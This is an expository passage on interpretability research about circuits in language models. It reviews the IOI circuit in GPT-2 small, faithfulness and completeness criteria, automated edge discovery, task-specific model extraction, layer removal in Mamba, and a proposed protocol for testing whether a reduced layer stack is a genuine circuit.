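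Goliath's parents probably fit together because they were fine-tuned from the same weights, and fine-tuning may change the residual stream very little. In the tuned-lens experiments, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on general text and not significantly different on conversations. So Goliath is no evidence that separately pretrained language models would fit together without an adapter.

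The model card also gives no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the merge improved on either parent. An informative comparison would use the same 137-layer sequence with only Xwin's layers, then with only Euryale's. If either version did as well as Goliath, any gain over its parent would come from repeating layers, not from combining two models.

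## When a reduced stack counts as a circuit

If a truncated model still answers a set of questions correctly, one could call the remaining layers the circuit for that task, just as some people call a block that improves performance when repeated a "reasoning circuit". "Circuit" could mean any of three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reduced model can do the task | High accuracy on inputs that played no part in choosing the layers |
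| It does the task as the full model does | Both models make the same errors and respond alike to the same internal changes |
| It is the part that the full model uses | In the full model, altering the kept parts changes the answer and altering the removed parts doesn't |

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting to show why a model's success at a task is weak evidence of how it does the task. Many algorithms can sort a list, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one produced it. Olah was writing about sparse replacements for model components, but the same problem applies to truncated models.

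A reduced model can also work the same way as the full model without being the part that the full model uses. For example, it may keep only a backup that is identical to that part but normally idle.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence that names two people and then mentions one of them again. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all of them.

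They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they took its output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, fed it only to a chosen later component, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which carry out three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred and record where.
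2. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also has two negative name-mover heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, and eight backup heads. Removing all the regular name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

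The count of 26 covers only attention heads. The reduced model that Wang and colleagues tested also kept every MLP, normalization step and embedding. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with the same template but three different names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept too much information, such as the repetition of one name.

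Write $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, and $M \setminus K$ for the model without a set of heads $K$. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ | Gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | $F(C \setminus K)$ stays close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of circuit heads | Small gaps for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a greedy search |
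| Minimality | Each head matters, at least after some other heads are removed | Every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value |

The completeness criterion detects circuits that leave out backup components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example, in which a model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all give the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, but doesn't settle which of the other two is right. If an experimenter sets A to 0 when the input is 1, however, the full model still outputs 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is set to 0, so only the circuit with both components is complete.

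The IOI circuit failed the hardest version of this test. For some sets of heads, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model left their logit differences 3.09 apart, most of the full model's original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1, but simple removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. Testing only faithfulness would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit.

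The faithfulness score also depends on how the other components are removed. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating connections instead of heads, separately at each token position, gave a median score well over 100%. The reduced model then separated the two names more strongly than GPT-2 does, so it did not reproduce the full model's behaviour.

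Wang and colleagues also predicted that if GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should make it err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This is better evidence of the model's method than a high score on ordinary sentences, though the researchers note that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

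### Blocks, heads and edges

A block of GPT-2 small contains 12 heads and an MLP with 3,072 neurons, which serve many tasks. Deleting the block removes all of them at every position. Circuit researchers usually work with edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. Suppose component $i$ normally adds $o_i$ to the stream but would add $o_i'$ on an altered prompt. Patching the edge from $i$ to $j$ changes only the input of $j$:

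$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - o_i + o_i'$$

Every other component still receives $o_i$. Deleting a block, by contrast, cuts every edge into and out of its heads and MLP.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods for finding edges automatically. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) works backwards from the output and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's predictions. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. Edge pruning freezes the model's weights and uses gradient descent on on-off switches to learn which edges to keep.

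These methods can find very small circuits. *GKnow* (2026) reports that in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a circuit of 10,000 edges contains under 1% of the model's edges. But a small circuit isn't necessarily specific to its task. In the same study, a circuit found for one gender-related task reproduced the model's behaviour on a second task better than the circuit found for that second task.

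Searching over edges is also much more flexible than searching over layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so deleting layers allows only 4,096 stacks, while its edges, about 32,500 of them, allow $2^{32{,}500}$ subgraphs. A search over that many subgraphs may find one that does the task in a way the full model never does, even though no weight has changed. Running the same search on a randomly initialized model would help measure this risk.

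A greedy search can also keep parts that the task doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small network whose output, for inputs from 0 to 1, amounts to

$$x - x + x$$

with each term supplied by a different unit. Removing the first unit gives 0, removing the second gives $2x$, and removing the third gives 0. A search that tests one unit at a time therefore keeps all three, although the third is enough by itself. Layers that cancel each other's output could mislead a layer-by-layer search in the same way.

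### A task-specific model that runs alone

Most circuit experiments keep the whole model in memory and overwrite parts of it, which makes the model slower. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) instead built smaller models by removing parts of GPT-2 small, with no further training.

Their procedure goes through the heads from the last layer to the first. It temporarily replaces each head's output with its average over example prompts, then uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If removing the head increases the divergence by less than a set threshold, the procedure deletes the head's weights and adds the average to the residual stream as a constant. It can treat MLPs the same way.

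The researchers tested this on IOI, on predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, and on completing the year a war ended so that it is later than the year the war began. The table gives averages over five runs. Sizes exclude the embeddings.

| Task | MLPs | Weights removed | Accuracy | Change from GPT-2 small (points) | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | all kept | 33% | 99.9% | +9.3 | 84% |
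| Acronyms | some removed | 64% | 78.6% | −12.0 | 86% |
| IOI | all kept | 29% | 100% | +2.9 | 58% |
| IOI | some removed | 72% | 96.5% | −1.7 | 83% |
| Later year | all kept | 33% | 100% | 0.0 | 78% |
| Later year | some removed | 83% | 99.8% | −0.1 | 88% |

One acronym model had two heads and all 12 MLPs, and it got every validation prompt right. With all MLPs kept, the IOI models had about 20 heads, judging from their size. The smallest models save less memory than the table suggests, because it leaves out the roughly 39 million weights in GPT-2 small's embeddings. With those included, the reduction falls from 72% to about 49% for IOI and from 83% to about 57% for years. The time savings are larger than the weight savings, so some of the time savings probably come from lower software overhead.

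The reduced models can do their tasks on prompts of the same form, but they don't always do them as GPT-2 small does. Three of their six average scores are lower than the full model's, and two are higher. On acronyms, the best reduced model was right on at least 9% of prompts where the full model was wrong. Those correct answers are useful in a product, but a faithful copy would have repeated the full model's errors.

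### What the constants carry

When the researchers set removed parts to zero instead of their average output, they could shrink the acronym model by only about 20% before its accuracy collapsed. One reason is that zeroing removes this average output, which mean ablation preserves. But the averages may also contain part of the answer.

Suppose a head outputs 1 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second. Over an even mixture of both orders, its average output is 0, so replacing the head with this average removes the information about name order. If the repeated name comes first in every example, the average is 1, which matches the head's output on each example, so the replacement has no effect.

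García-Carrasco and colleagues used a single template for IOI, as in "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The repeated name always comes first and the answer is always the second name, so a model that copied the second name would score 100%. In the original circuit, information about the position of the repeated name matters more than information about which name it is. That position never changes in this template, so the averages can supply it.

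This might explain why the reduced models contained so few of the known circuit heads. They kept 57% of them when all MLPs stayed and 36% when some MLPs were removed. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute very little and that an average can replace others. This could be tested by running the extracted model on sentences with the names in the opposite order. If it still copied the second name, the averages would have been replacing the missing heads.

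The year task shows how a model can pass without doing any useful computation. When the researchers zero-ablated almost the entire model, accuracy rose to 100%. They think the model was probably answering "99" every time, which is later than any starting year in the examples. Measuring KL divergence would have revealed the difference, because GPT-2 small spreads its probability over many valid years.

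### Half the layers of Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a version of the same task to test what happens when whole layers are removed. Mamba's layers carry information forward through a short convolution and a running memory of earlier tokens, instead of the attention used in a transformer. Mamba does have a residual stream, so setting a layer's output to zero works as it does in a transformer. The model tested has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, and it answers about 96% of the paper's prompts correctly.

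The researchers repeatedly removed the layer whose removal reduced accuracy the least. They could remove about half the layers with little effect, and they found similar robustness in GPT-2 small. When they removed layers individually from the full model, the first layer and layer 39, counting from 0, were crucial.

Deleting either the first layer or layer 39 makes the model fail, but a finer experiment showed that they matter for different reasons. The researchers blocked the useful flow of information between tokens in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always among the restored layers, but the first layer was needed in only 18% of cases. This suggests that the first layer mostly processes each token on its own, while layer 39 moves information about names between tokens.

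Whole-layer removal and circuit analysis both suggest that most of a model is unnecessary for IOI, but they keep very different parts of it. Removing half the layers of GPT-2 small would leave 72 heads and 6 MLPs, but not the complete IOI circuit. The heads in the circuit's later stages occupy layers 7 to 11, counting from 0, and depend on induction and previous-token heads in earlier layers, so the circuit has heads in at least seven layers. A six-layer model that does the task must therefore be missing some of them. It could be using the same steps with fewer copies of each head, relying on backup heads, or solving the task in another way, and its accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

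### A solution with two heads

A much smaller model can solve a simplified version of the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on sequences such as "John Mary John" followed by a marker, after which the model must answer "Mary". The task uses only six names, and the models have no MLPs or normalization.

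A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was always right. One head mostly raises both names together, and the other mostly raises the correct name and lowers the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ are the output directions for the correct and wrong names, the sum is roughly

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

so the wrong name cancels out.

This shows that a small solution exists, not that GPT-2 small uses it. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complex than a single task requires, because those models learn many tasks at once. GPT-2 also has to recognize names in ordinary sentences, which the tiny models never do.

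Even models this small can learn different methods. A model with two layers of one head each also did well, but its second head depended on the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. The evidence that the two-head model learned a general rule is also incomplete, because every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, which left no new ones to test it on.

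### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that do the same task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set removed edges to zero rather than to their average values, which could have carried information. For IOI, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit.

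The circuits share twice as many edges as two random sets of these sizes would (about 46), despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance. Across 20 such circuits, 11 edges appeared in every one, whereas random sets of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. So the circuits are very different overall but seem to share a small core.

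The researchers then reduced this core to three edges, which gave 86.7% accuracy with everything else set to zero. The path runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values read by head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. In the original IOI work, that head is one of the two negative name movers, and it works against the correct answer in the full model.

The head could produce the right answer alone by counting names. The three edges give it no information about where to attend, so it should weight every position about equally. It would then lower the logit of each name once for every time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher logit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it fits the published path. If it is correct, the circuit solves the task differently from the full model, which mostly copies the right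 name.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. When they banned all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task, but it did find good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names. The split task is easier, though, which weakens the argument. Once the order is fixed, the answer is always at the same place among the names, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

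They also conclude that all the circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backups, which activate only after damage. The experiments don't quite establish this. Every edge carries something in a normal run, but a set of edges that works alone may contribute little to the full model's answer, or even oppose it, as the three-edge circuit appears to.

The circuit found also depends on the method. Changing only the order in which ACDC tests heads within a layer produced circuits that averaged about 353 edges and all shared 174. In edge pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when the goal was to match the full model's probabilities, but by only 6.4% when it was just to get the right name. Requiring a circuit to match the whole output distribution therefore rules out many alternatives.

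*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices of analysis and found that the resulting circuits could not replace one another. This counts against the reply that circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation.

*How far can observation take us* finds the same problem in a network small enough to check completely. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. Adding noise or using much larger inputs did not clearly separate the best two.

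A follow-up experiment changed the values of individual neurons. When the changed neurons were shared by the subcircuit and the full network, and their values stayed within the normal range, one subcircuit tracked the full network slightly better than the others. Changing neurons outside the subcircuits had little effect as long as the values were normal. Values far outside that range changed the full network's behaviour in ways that no subcircuit predicted. This failure is weaker evidence against the subcircuits than a failure with normal values would be, because almost any connected neuron can disrupt the output if its value is extreme enough.

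### A protocol for reduced stacks

An experimenter who wants to call a set of layers a circuit could run the following tests in order, since there is little point in testing how a reduced model works if it fails on new inputs.

1. **Use new inputs.** Choose the layers on one set of prompts and test them on another, with different words, templates and word orders. If constants replace the removed layers, compute them on text where the answer varies in every relevant way, and report the result of plain deletion too.

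2. **Compare with random layer subsets.** The random stacks should have the same number of layers and keep the same indispensable ones, such as the first. If six of GPT-2 small's 12 layers remain and the first is always kept, there are only 462 possible stacks, so an experimenter can test them all. Deleting 8 of 32 layers while keeping the first allows about 7.9 million, and a few hundred random ones would do. If many of them score as well as the chosen stack on new prompts, the chosen layers are not special. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, used a similar control in GPT-2 small. Removing the paths they had linked to a skill changed the model's output on almost every example, while removing about 500 random paths did far less.

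3. **Compare errors as well as successes.** In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its IOI prompts right, which leaves about 203 errors per 1,000. If a reduced model had the same accuracy but unrelated errors, the two would share only about 41. If it used the same method, they should share many more, usually with the same wrong answer. On easy prompts where the model is right 99.3% of the time, there are only about 7 errors per 1,000, so this test needs harder prompts. Sentences that repeat both names would be a good choice, because they are known to mislead GPT-2. KL divergence adds a comparison of the probabilities on every prompt.

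4. **Change something inside the reduced model.** Take the output of one kept layer on a different prompt, for example with the two names exchanged, and insert it into both models. If they work the same way, their logit differences should move in the same direction and by similar amounts. Then remove the same kept layers from both models, alone and in groups. If the full model still succeeds where the reduced one fails, it has another way to do the task.

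5. **Change something outside it.** In the full model, replace the outputs of the removed layers with their outputs on other prompts, first one layer at a time and then together. The answers should stay the same. Start with values that occur in normal use, and treat failures under extreme values as weaker evidence. If ordinary changes outside the stack alter the answer, the full model is using something that the reduced stack lacks, even if the stack scores 100% by itself.
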